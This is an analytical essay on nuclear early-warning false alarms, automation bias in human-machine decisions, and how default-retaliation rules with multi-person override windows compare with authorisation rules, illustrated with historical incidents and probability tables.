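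According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the data behind the 1979 alarm came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. NORAD was using the software to test its computers, and the data somehow reached the live display. Newspapers had instead blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

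Accounts also differ on how long the alarm lasted. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives three minutes, the Union of Concerned Scientists six, and a later collection from the National Security Archive eight, perhaps because they count different moments as the end. Before the alarm was over, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The other side can mistake such precautions for preparations to attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

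The 1980 failure began with the messages NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine missiles, then more 18 seconds later, then none. Bomber crews started their engines. But Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no launches. The numbers the two posts received also differed.

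In both cases the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so adding another sensor to the same computers would not have helped. Officers caught the errors because they could check sensor data that the fault had not affected. NORAD later moved its tests to a separate site, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, in most situations, they should compare NORAD's messages with the direct data before alerting crews. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, concluded that such changes should prevent the same errors. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might still cause another false alert, and trusted "human safeguards" to stop it from going further.

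A system that combines sensor data automatically can make it harder to check whether separate kinds of sensor agree. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think that China probably does not require two separate kinds of sensor to agree. Chinese military researchers are developing software, often with machine learning, that combines readings from many sensors into one verdict. This reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, but can make it difficult to trace which sensor detected what. Richter and Tom rely mainly on technical journals and public commentary, and concede that outsiders cannot judge Chinese launch procedures with much confidence.

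In 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The rocket looked as if it might be a missile fired from a submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything.

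### What a person adds

A sensor can detect a launch without showing the reason for it. Judging the reason takes knowledge of the political and military situation, which Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, thinks AI systems may lack. In March 1980, for instance, American sensors correctly detected Soviet submarine missiles launched near the Kuril Islands as part of a training exercise. Launches there were common, but the area that one of the missiles might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that the conference call to assess the threat ended after five minutes, once officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on the Soviet side of the Pacific.

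Petrov had less evidence. He was on duty in a Soviet warning bunker when a new satellite system indicated one American missile and then four more, and he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and order a response, and nobody knows whether they would have. The popular version, which The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) repeats, therefore overstates what is known when it says that only his doubts stopped the Soviet Union from retaliating.

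Petrov's case shows that a person can catch a machine's mistake, but a single case is weak evidence of how often people do. Petrov later described his decision as a 50-50 guess. His main argument would also have been wrong if five real missiles had been heading for the Soviet leadership, and retaliation by default is supposed to deter small decapitating strikes, among other attacks. The public record of false alarms is also biased toward those that people caught, because if officers had believed one, the resulting war might have left nobody to record it.

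What officers know about world events helps them dismiss an alarm in quiet times, but can make them believe one in a crisis. Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, thinks the American false alarms could have led officers to launch the bombers, or do something worse, if they had happened during serious tension with Moscow or coincided with Soviet missile tests.

### Trusting the machine too much

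Petrov distrusted his computer, but people often trust automated systems too readily and overlook problems that those systems have not flagged. This tendency, called *automation bias*, may have contributed to the Patriot missile crews' shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and AI systems have improved greatly since.

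Newer studies have found automation bias among experts, though mostly in medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology specialists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. AI advice improved their accuracy overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first answer about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

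In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors chatbot advice and, for one group, planted errors in half of the cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice contained no errors, even though all of them had taken a course on using AI.

Diagnosing patients is very different from judging a missile warning, so these figures don't transfer directly. Still, a human check that failed 7% of the time would be less reliable than the second sensor in the illustrative example, which fails 1% of the time. Agahi suggests that AI could also help officers by comparing a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or by detecting when a sensor is behaving oddly.

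*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a case from the war with Iran. That spring, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, but the report was false because an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo.

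According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the ship's cargo. The result was false, and officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that military planes were already in the air, and that one source thought the incident had "almost started a war". CNN's account of the incident relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

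Keating sees this as a textbook case of automation bias, but notes that CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst had used AI or how anyone discovered the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, says that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

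A false report of this kind could seriously damage verification. Officials use intelligence to estimate how likely an attack is, and in the illustrative example, putting the chance of attack that week at 1% raised the probability that a single alarm was real from 0.5% to 72%. If AI systems with the same weakness process both the sensor data and the intelligence, a person comparing the two may mistake one error for two independent pieces of evidence.

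### Waiting for the explosions

Officials can avoid many of these mistakes by waiting until nuclear weapons go off. American satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and Hayes notes that commanders must assess each explosion separately, even after confirming others. Suppose that a false report of a nuclear explosion comes once in 100 years and that an independent second source wrongly confirms one in 1,000 such reports. If the sources detect real attacks as well as the missile sensors do, a confirmed report would be right about 99% of the time, compared with 33% for the missile warning.

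Explosion sensors can also leave doubt. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the ocean south of Africa that resembled a nuclear test, and experts still disagree about what it was. An attack on a city would leave far more evidence.

Waiting until an attack has done its damage means that the weapons, the officials who must confirm the attack, and their means of communication all have to survive it. In 1997 a US official said that American policy was to confirm an attack "with actual detonations before retaliating". But Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist cited by the National Security Archive, argued that this safeguard had weakened after planners adopted, in the late 1970s, an option to launch while an attack was still under way.

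An override window that lasts longer than the missiles' flight offers some of the benefits of both methods. Suppose officials start a 60-minute countdown when they confirm a missile warning, and the missiles would take 30 minutes to arrive. If nothing has exploded after 30 minutes, the people entitled to cancel have another 30 minutes to do so, though enough of them must still be reachable and agree.

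Even a confirmed explosion may not reveal who was responsible. Satellites can often trace a ballistic missile to its launch site, but officials could still be unsure who fired a missile from a submarine or hid a bomb on a ship. Cyberattacks are usually even harder to attribute. The officials in the opening example had 25 minutes to decide whether the neighbour had destroyed their capital, and after four days of crisis they would have been inclined to suspect the neighbour whatever the evidence showed.

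## What the default does to the people who can stop it

Once the officials in the bunkers confirm the attack at 2:25, the outcome depends on the president, the defence minister and the head of the armed forces. Because retaliation is the default, whoever wants to hold back has to act to stop it. The default can therefore change the outcome even if nobody changes their mind about whether retaliating is wise.

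### The burden moves to whoever wants restraint

Suppose the minister's telephone works after all, and the minister wants the missiles to launch while the general wants to cancel. The general must reach the minister or the president, prove who he is and get a second cancellation, whereas the minister doesn't have to do anything, because launching is the default.

The general also has to give reasons, even though the override rule may not require any, because he needs to persuade a colleague to set aside both a commitment that the president armed on Monday and a finding that officials have just confirmed. "I'm not sure" is a weak argument against those. Because retaliation is the default, the minister never has to argue for destroying a foreign city.

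The general also has to succeed by 3:25. The minister may have good reason to ask for another satellite reading or a lawyer's opinion, but every minute this takes brings the launch closer. Under an authorisation rule, the same delay would favour the general.

Much of this effect would occur even if the default had no psychological influence. Imagine a single leader who can order retaliation under an authorisation rule or cancel it under a default rule. Suppose that the leader gives no instruction 40% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to want either outcome. Retaliation then follows 30% of the time under the authorisation rule and 70% of the time under the default. The 40-point gap comes entirely from the cases where the leader gives no instruction. If the leader also deferred to the default in half the cases where they wanted to cancel, the gap would grow by only another 15 points.

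### What experiments on defaults have found

People defer to defaults, though how much varies widely. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) reported an online experiment that asked people whether they would be organ donors if they moved to a new state. 42% agreed to donate when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default.

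The 79% figure is the most useful of these for retaliation. Most people were willing to donate when asked outright, so a default in favour of donating hardly changed the rate, while a default against it cut the rate by nearly half. If most leaders would hold back when asked outright, default retaliation resembles the default against donating, because both go against what most people would otherwise choose.

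Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Consent rates ran from about 4% to 28% where people had to opt in, and from 86% to almost 100% where they had to opt out. But the opt-out figures count everyone who didn't opt out as a donor, whether they agreed or never responded. The figures are also a poor measure of how many transplants took place. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the evidence, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health services that recover and transplant organs.

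Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues later pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. According to Columbia Business School's *Defaults are not same default*, the average effect was between 0.63 and 0.68 standard deviations, and when people had two options, they chose the preselected one 27% more on average. That average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds none.

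It also hides wide variation between studies. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) notes that individual results in the pooled studies ranged from −0.5, where the default backfired, to 2. Differences in subject and study design explained less than a tenth of this variation. In one case it cites, 75% of parents accepted a vaccine for their sons when the default was not to vaccinate, but 52% did when the default was to vaccinate.

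White and colleagues suspected that time was part of the explanation. In their first experiment, 122 people earned an extra ten cents. The money went to a children's cancer charity either unless they clicked on a smiley face or only if they clicked on it. Later experiments limited how long people had to choose, in some cases to two seconds. Across the experiments, a default in favour of donating raised donations when people had little time and made little or no difference when they had more. The default worked even on people who did not know that their time was limited, which suggests that they could not consider the alternative or switch to it fast enough.

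"Longer" here still means seconds or minutes, and two earlier studies of slower decisions had found that time made no difference. A 14-minute override window would be ample for deciding whether to give away ten cents, but it could feel as short as two seconds to someone who has to find out whether a nuclear attack is real and get a colleague to agree.

### Blame for acting and blame for doing nothing

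*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. For example, a parent may refuse a vaccine because it might injure their child, even though the disease is more likely to do so.

Under an authorisation rule, this bias favours restraint, because ordering a nuclear strike clearly causes harm and a leader who never gives the order has done nothing. Under a default, it favours launch, because officials must act to stop it. An official who lets the time run out can attribute the launch to the enemy and to the president who armed the commitment, while one who cancels has acted and may be blamed if the enemy attacks again.

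The reversal is unlikely to be complete. Letting missiles kill millions of people when a phone call would stop them may feel much like killing those people. People also blame inaction more readily when someone had a duty to act, and anyone entitled to cancel a nuclear launch has such a duty. A government could strengthen that duty by requiring everyone who holds it to record a decision, so that no one could avoid choosing by letting the deadline pass.

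### How far this applies to commanders

A default should influence a commander less than a volunteer with ten cents at stake. The commander faces enormous stakes and has thought about the question before, probably with strong feelings, and defaults have less influence on people who already know what they want. Defaults can still affect serious decisions, though. White and colleagues cite a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when it was not.

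Other features of military command should make a default stronger. Officers follow procedures they have practised many times, and a default that the president has armed carries far more authority than a box on a form. Officers may also be exhausted, frightened and unsure of the facts. A default probably pushes commanders in the same direction as consumers, but the consumer studies can't show how far. The best available evidence on that comes from weapons that already fire unless somebody stops them.

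### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The "Confirm" button on the Patriot air-defence system belongs to its semi-automatic mode. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) call the two modes "management by consent" and "management by exception", which correspond closely to an authorisation rule and a default.

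The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once somebody authorized Safeguard to engage, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a nuclear war, where anything coming over the horizon was likely to be hostile, but not for Patriot, which works in lower and more crowded skies.

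Speed was the reason for using it in Iraq, where some missiles would land three or four minutes after launch. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and certainly or probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same skies, and Patriot batteries shot down two of the aircraft, killing three people.

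The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had failed, probably without the aircrew knowing. The Patriot computer classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had a poor picture of what else was flying. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

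In the Ministry of Defence's account, the crew decided to fire and launched the missile themselves, though people often describe that minute as the time they had to stop an automatic shot. Hawley, however, traces both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Whichever account of the Tornado is right, the Army had taught its crews to react quickly and trust the system, so requiring human consent might not have saved the aircraft.

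The loss of an American F/A-18 on 2 April is a clearer example of a default. After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

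The officer had started a default without realising it. He could have stopped it, because operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not doing so, which shows that a military inquiry may well blame someone for not cancelling. Hawley considers the reprimand unfair and thinks the evidence looked clear only in hindsight. An officer who doesn't know that a countdown is running, or who believes the information that started it, has no reason to try to stop it.

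Having more people involved did not prevent the error in this case. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together could create false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft.

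The inquiries blamed different things. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Defense Science Board criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units, and a "largely automatic" way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. According to *Machine Failing*, an Army laboratory began by studying how alert the operators had been and ended by warning against blaming them too much for problems that originated in the design.

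Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an Army briefing which said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied". The same could happen to people who are entitled to cancel a nuclear launch, since they would hope never to do it. The general in charge of Army air defence described the problem of staying alert as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

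### What changed after the shootdowns

Commanders responded by abandoning the default. They barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic launcher modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. Hawley writes that the Air Force also barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but it might also have failed to stop further missiles, because approval would often have taken longer than the missile's flight. Hawley writes that the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight", and that luckily no more missiles came.

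The Army later added more oversight to each decision to fire and taught crews to question the system's output. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, that crews still moved on before they became expert, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot among several American weapons that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions, and argues that once such a system is in service, the conditions for overseeing it are "largely fixed".

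Patriot's operators were fairly junior and had a minute or so to think, whereas an override of default retaliation would belong to a few senior people with more time. Another difference is that default retaliation requires officials to confirm the attack before the countdown starts.

Requiring a positive human order to fire does not prevent such disasters either. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. *Machine Failing* blames a display that made operators work out changes in height for themselves in the four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

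A more recent case shows how slowly people can react even when the mistake is obvious. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. People made the decision to fire, which a Navy investigation called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also mentions a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning others on board did not challenge the mistake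 strongly enough.

### How long the override window is

Five minutes is a long time when missiles are on their way. If a state wants to launch before they land, its override window is

window = flight time − detection − conference − launch,

where launch is the time the state needs to get its own missiles away after the last chance to cancel. Suppose that the enemy's missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, that sensors need 3 minutes to detect them, that officials confer for 8 minutes before confirming the attack, and that launching takes 5. That leaves 14 minutes. A delay like the one over the Red Sea would use up more than a third of it.

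| Plan | Minutes available | Detection | Conference | Launch | Override window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch before missiles with a 30-minute flight land | 30 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 14 minutes |
| Launch before missiles with a 15-minute flight land | 15 | 3 | 8 | 5 | None (1 minute short) |
| Launch before missiles with a 12-minute flight land | 12 | 3 | 8 | 5 | None (4 minutes short) |
| Launch within six hours after impact | 360 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 344 minutes |

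On these figures, any flight of 16 minutes or less leaves no time to cancel the launch. The state would have to shorten the conference, which weakens verification, or give up launching before impact. Even with a longer flight, each minute officials spend checking the warning leaves one minute less to cancel.

The people entitled to cancel also can't spend all 14 minutes deciding. If it takes 4 minutes to reach them and 5 to brief them, they have 5 left to decide and agree. In the false alarm of 1983, Soviet officers needed more than 20 minutes to be sure that no missiles were coming. In the 30-minute example, the last chance to cancel comes 22 minutes after detection, so they might have become sure shortly before or shortly after it.

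If a state plans to retaliate after impact, flight time no longer limits the window for an override. In the table's last row, detection means confirming nuclear explosions, and the six hours are how long the state can count on its weapons and communications to last. A state with submarines safely at sea might allow days. White and colleagues' results suggest that a longer window would also weaken the default's psychological effect, since people would have time to consider the alternative. But many more people may be unreachable after a nuclear attack.

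### Whether a default gives leaders more time

The default could relieve some pressure as well as create it. Under an authorisation rule, a president who hears of incoming missiles may fear dying before giving an order, which is a reason to order retaliation at once, on evidence that could be false. If retaliation will go ahead without that order, the president can wait. Letting the president wait is also the aim of the "decide under attack" proposal.

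This works only if the window closes after impact. In the 30-minute example, officials confirm the attack at minute 11, and the president has until minute 25 to order a launch under an authorisation rule or to cancel one under a default. The time pressure is the same under both rules, and the deadline falls five minutes before the explosions that would show whether the warning was real.

Starting the countdown only after confirmed explosions relieves some leaders more than others. A president in the target city who wants to retaliate can stop worrying about giving the order, because dying won't prevent the launch. A president who would rather hold back doesn't get that relief, because if the warning is real, the missiles may kill the president before the countdown begins.

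## How many people must agree to cancel

When everyone entitled to cancel is reachable and makes a decision, "k must cancel" is the same rule as "n − k + 1 must authorise". The default matters only when somebody is silent. The proof for three people takes two lines:

1. If two must cancel, retaliation goes ahead when no more than one person cancels.
2. If all three decide, at least two of them then want to launch, which is exactly what a rule that two must authorise requires.

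If any one of the three officials can cancel, retaliation goes ahead only when all three let it, which is equivalent to requiring all three to authorise it. If all three must agree to cancel, any one of them can cause a launch by refusing. A government that would never trust a single official to start a nuclear war should therefore not require unanimous cancellation, even though that rule sounds cautious.

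Now let a be the number of people who want to launch, c the number who cancel and s the number who are silent, so that a + c + s = n. Retaliation by default goes ahead when c is less than k, which is the same as

a + s ≥ n − k + 1.

The matching authorisation rule requires a ≥ n − k + 1, leaving out s, the number of silent people. A default therefore counts every silent person as a vote to launch. In the opening example, only the general made a decision, and he cancelled. Under the default, the dead president and the unreachable minister counted as two votes to launch, which was enough to launch the missiles.

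### A worked example

Suppose each of three people can be reached 90% of the time. Anyone reached recognizes a false alarm 80% of the time and mistakes a real attack for a false alarm 10% of the time. Each person then cancels with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 after a false alarm and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 after a real attack. These figures are illustrative and apply once officials have confirmed the alarm and started the countdown.

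The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied how groups of fallible people accept or reject projects. If each person approves independently with probability p, the chance that at least k of n approve is

h = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. Here the "project" is a cancellation. If two people must cancel, the chance that they do so after a false alarm is 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 + 0.72³, or about 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of wrongful retaliation.

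| Rule for three people | Wrongful retaliation, 90% reachable | Failed retaliation, 90% reachable | Wrongful retaliation, 30% reachable | Failed retaliation, 30% reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One must cancel | 2.2% | 24.6% | 43.9% | 8.7% |
| Two must cancel | 19.1% | 2.3% | 85.5% | 0.3% |
| Three must cancel | 62.7% | 0.1% | 98.6% | Under 0.1% |
| Two must authorise | 8.6% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 82.1% |
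| Two must authorise, or one if nobody else is reachable | 9.1% | 7.0% | 9.9% | 42.4% |

If all three people were always reachable, the two-person override and the two-person authorisation rule would each give 10.4% wrongful retaliation and 2.8% failed retaliation. A 10% chance of losing touch with each person nearly doubles wrongful retaliation under the override and more than triples failed retaliation under the authorisation rule.

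The gap widens if a real attack cuts reachability to 30%. The authorisation rule then fails 82% of the time, mostly because two people are no longer available to give the order, while the two-person override fails only 0.3% of the time. This difference is the best argument for the design. But a false alarm during a communications failure looks the same as a real attack that has killed the leaders, and the default launches in about 85% of such false alarms. A single fault could cause both the false alarm and the communications failure, for instance by putting false data on the warning screens and cutting the telephone lines. Officials might take the dead lines as further evidence of an attack.

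The value of the extra certainty depends on the attacker. In the province example, a 5% chance of retaliation was enough to deter the attacker, and an authorisation rule that fails 82% of the time still leaves an 18% chance. Retaliation by default adds most against an attacker with more to gain or less to lose.

The table's last row treats silence in a third way. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein 2019), a study of whether one person or several should control nuclear use, describes a proposal by Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists. The president would need the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, but could act alone if nobody could reach them within a reasonable time. The table adapts this to three equal officials, any of whom may decide alone if the other two are unreachable. If each official has a 30% chance of being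 reachable, the rule fails about 42% of the time, and about 34 of those 42 percentage points come from cases in which nobody is reachable. The chance of wrongful retaliation is about 10%, compared with 85% for the two-person override. A state could therefore recover much of what it loses in a decapitating attack without launching by default when nobody responds.

### Choosing the number

*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) gives a simple way to find the best threshold. For each possible number of approvals, one works out how likely the project is to be good. The best threshold is the smallest number at which approving is worthwhile on average.

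In the example, a person is eight times as likely to cancel after a false alarm as after a real attack (0.72 ÷ 0.09), and about 0.31 times as likely not to cancel (0.28 ÷ 0.91). One cancellation out of three therefore multiplies the odds that the alarm is false by 8 × 0.31², or about 0.76, which makes a real attack slightly more likely than before. Two cancellations multiply the odds by about 20, and three by 512.

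The right number then depends on how reliable the verification was and how much worse wrongful retaliation is than failed retaliation. If nuclear explosions are confirmed, the earlier figure of 99% reliability means the odds of a false alarm start at 1 to 99. Requiring two people to cancel is then best if wrongful retaliation is between about 5 and 131 times as bad as failed retaliation. If it is worse than that, one person should be enough.

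In the earlier illustration, a missile warning from two independent sensors was right only 33% of the time, so one person should be enough to cancel even if wrongful retaliation is no worse than failing to retaliate after a real attack. If wrongful retaliation is more than about 17 times as bad, the state should not retaliate on that evidence even when nobody cancels. A multi-party override therefore suits a state that can wait for explosions before retaliating much better than one that launches on warning. The state also has to judge how bad each error is before any attack, since the main purpose of promising retaliation is to prevent one.

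Adding people can reduce both errors. If three of five must cancel, with the other figures unchanged and reachability at 90%, wrongful retaliation falls from 19% to 14% and failed retaliation from 2.3% to 0.6%. But larger groups take longer. Sah and Stiglitz note that if each person needs r minutes to share what they know, n people need nr minutes when everyone can listen at once, and nr(n − 1) minutes when they speak in pairs. At one minute each, five people would need 5 minutes on a shared call or 20 minutes in one-to-one calls. The 14-minute override window in the missile example left 5 minutes to decide and agree.

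### Three people who share one mistake

These figures all assume that the three people judge the evidence independently. Officials who read the same briefing may all be right or all be wrong. The next table keeps each person's error rates and the 90% reachability, and compares independent judgements with the extreme case in which every reachable person comes to the same conclusion.

| Rule | Wrongful retaliation, independent judgements | Wrongful retaliation, one shared judgement | Failed retaliation, independent judgements | Failed retaliation, one shared judgement |
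|---|---|---|---|---|
| One must cancel | 2.2% | 20.1% | 24.6% | 10.0% |
| Two must cancel | 19.1% | 22.2% | 2.3% | 9.7% |
| Three must cancel | 62.7% | 41.7% | 0.1% | 7.3% |

If only one official can cancel, the chance of wrongful retaliation is 28%. Letting any one of three people cancel cuts that to 2.2% if they judge independently, but only to about 20% if they share one judgement, because the extra people then help only when others are unreachable. With a shared judgement, there is also no lone dissenter for a one-person override to protect, and requiring a second person to agree does little to prevent a mistaken cancellation. Real groups fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared judgement.

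Talking can move a group towards either extreme. The general may know something the minister doesn't, and a multi-party override forces him to pass it on. But Sah warns that communication can spread errors, which he calls a "mutual contamination of information". If the president says at the start of a call that the attack is real, the other two may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. A government could ask each person to record a first judgement before hearing the others, though this would use up some of the override window.

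Shared software may make the problem worse. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, distinguish automation bias from "algorithmic monoculture", in which reliance on shared models removes the differences in thinking that would let somebody notice what the models miss. Three officials may therefore all be relying on the same model's output. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* also warns that tools that make recommendations to commanders can lead to misidentified targets and unintended escalation, even when a human formally remains in control.

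Giving the three people different sources of information would help more than adding a fourth person who reads the same briefing. One could have a direct line to the radar stations and another to the embassy in the accused country. A direct line is useful only if its holder is trained to interpret what they hear and has enough standing to contradict the president.

### Jamming, forging and coercion

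If k of n people must agree to cancel, an enemy who wants to stop a launch has to produce k cancellations, whether by stealing codes, imitating voices or threatening families. Anyone who wants the launch to go ahead has to silence n − k + 1 people, so that fewer than k remain. Raising k by one means the enemy has to produce one more cancellation, but someone trying to block the override has to silence one fewer person.

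If two of three officials must agree to cancel (k = 2), either kind of sabotage requires two people. Suppose an enemy has a 20% chance of gaining control of each official's cancellation, independently of the others. Its chance of stopping retaliation is 49% if one cancellation is enough, about 10% if two are necessary and under 1% if all three are. But if all three cancellations pass through one switchboard, the enemy only needs to break into the switchboard.

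A state that launched a real attack has a strong reason to forge cancellations. A state wrongly accused of an attack wants the cancellation channel to stay open, and may even help repair it. A third party that hopes to start a war between the two states, such as a terrorist group or a rival of both, has a reason to jam the channel. It could fake an attack and then cut off the officials who might recognize the deception.

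Strict identity checks help against forgery but make it more likely that a genuine cancellation will be counted as silence. If the general's code card is in a burning building, for example, the system may reject his cancellation. A rejected message leaves the missiles where they are if launch requires authorisation, but helps to launch them if launch is the default. Codes also don't protect against a false alarm. Fersen (2026), in *Der Mensch am Schlüssel reicht nicht* ("The human at the key is not enough"), points out that an officer can carry out an authentic order that rests on a false assessment of the situation. Similarly, three officials with valid codes can all decide not to cancel because they believe a forged intelligence report.

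The location of the countdown also matters. If the clock is in a central bunker, a cancellation only has to reach the bunker, but an enemy who destroys the bunker may stop the launch. If each submarine has its own clock, destroying the bunker doesn't stop the retaliation, but a cancellation has to reach every submarine before the countdown ends. A deeply submerged submarine may not be able to receive a radio message. The state could order its submarines to come up at set times to listen, but this would make them easier to find.

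### Real rules guard against launching

Several nuclear states require more than one person to agree before a launch, but their known rules all guard against launching without enough agreement, not against failing to launch. The best known is the *two-person rule*, which forbids anyone from carrying out a critical step with a nuclear weapon while alone. Wellerstein points out that such a rule is standard wherever people handle nuclear weapons, except for the American president's sole authority to order a launch.

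Coded locks apply the same principle to the hardware. The American version, called a *permissive action link*, keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code, so the weapon stays locked if the code is lost. According to Wellerstein, commanders have sometimes resisted such measures because an enemy might think the measures made retaliation less certain. A default with an override would need a lock that works the opposite way, opening by itself at the deadline unless enough people enter a code to keep it shut.

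A few states reportedly require several people to agree on the decision itself. Wellerstein pieced together the rules below from public sources, and much about them remains uncertain.

| State | Reported rule | Doubt or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| France | The president holds half the codes and the head of the president's military staff holds the other half | It is unclear whether the military officer could start the process |
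| Russia | At least two of the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff must authorise | The president's consent may or may not be essential |
| China | The heads of two civilian committees must agree | The head of state led both committees when Wellerstein wrote |
| Israel | The prime minister and the defence minister must agree | Another minister takes part when the prime minister holds both posts |

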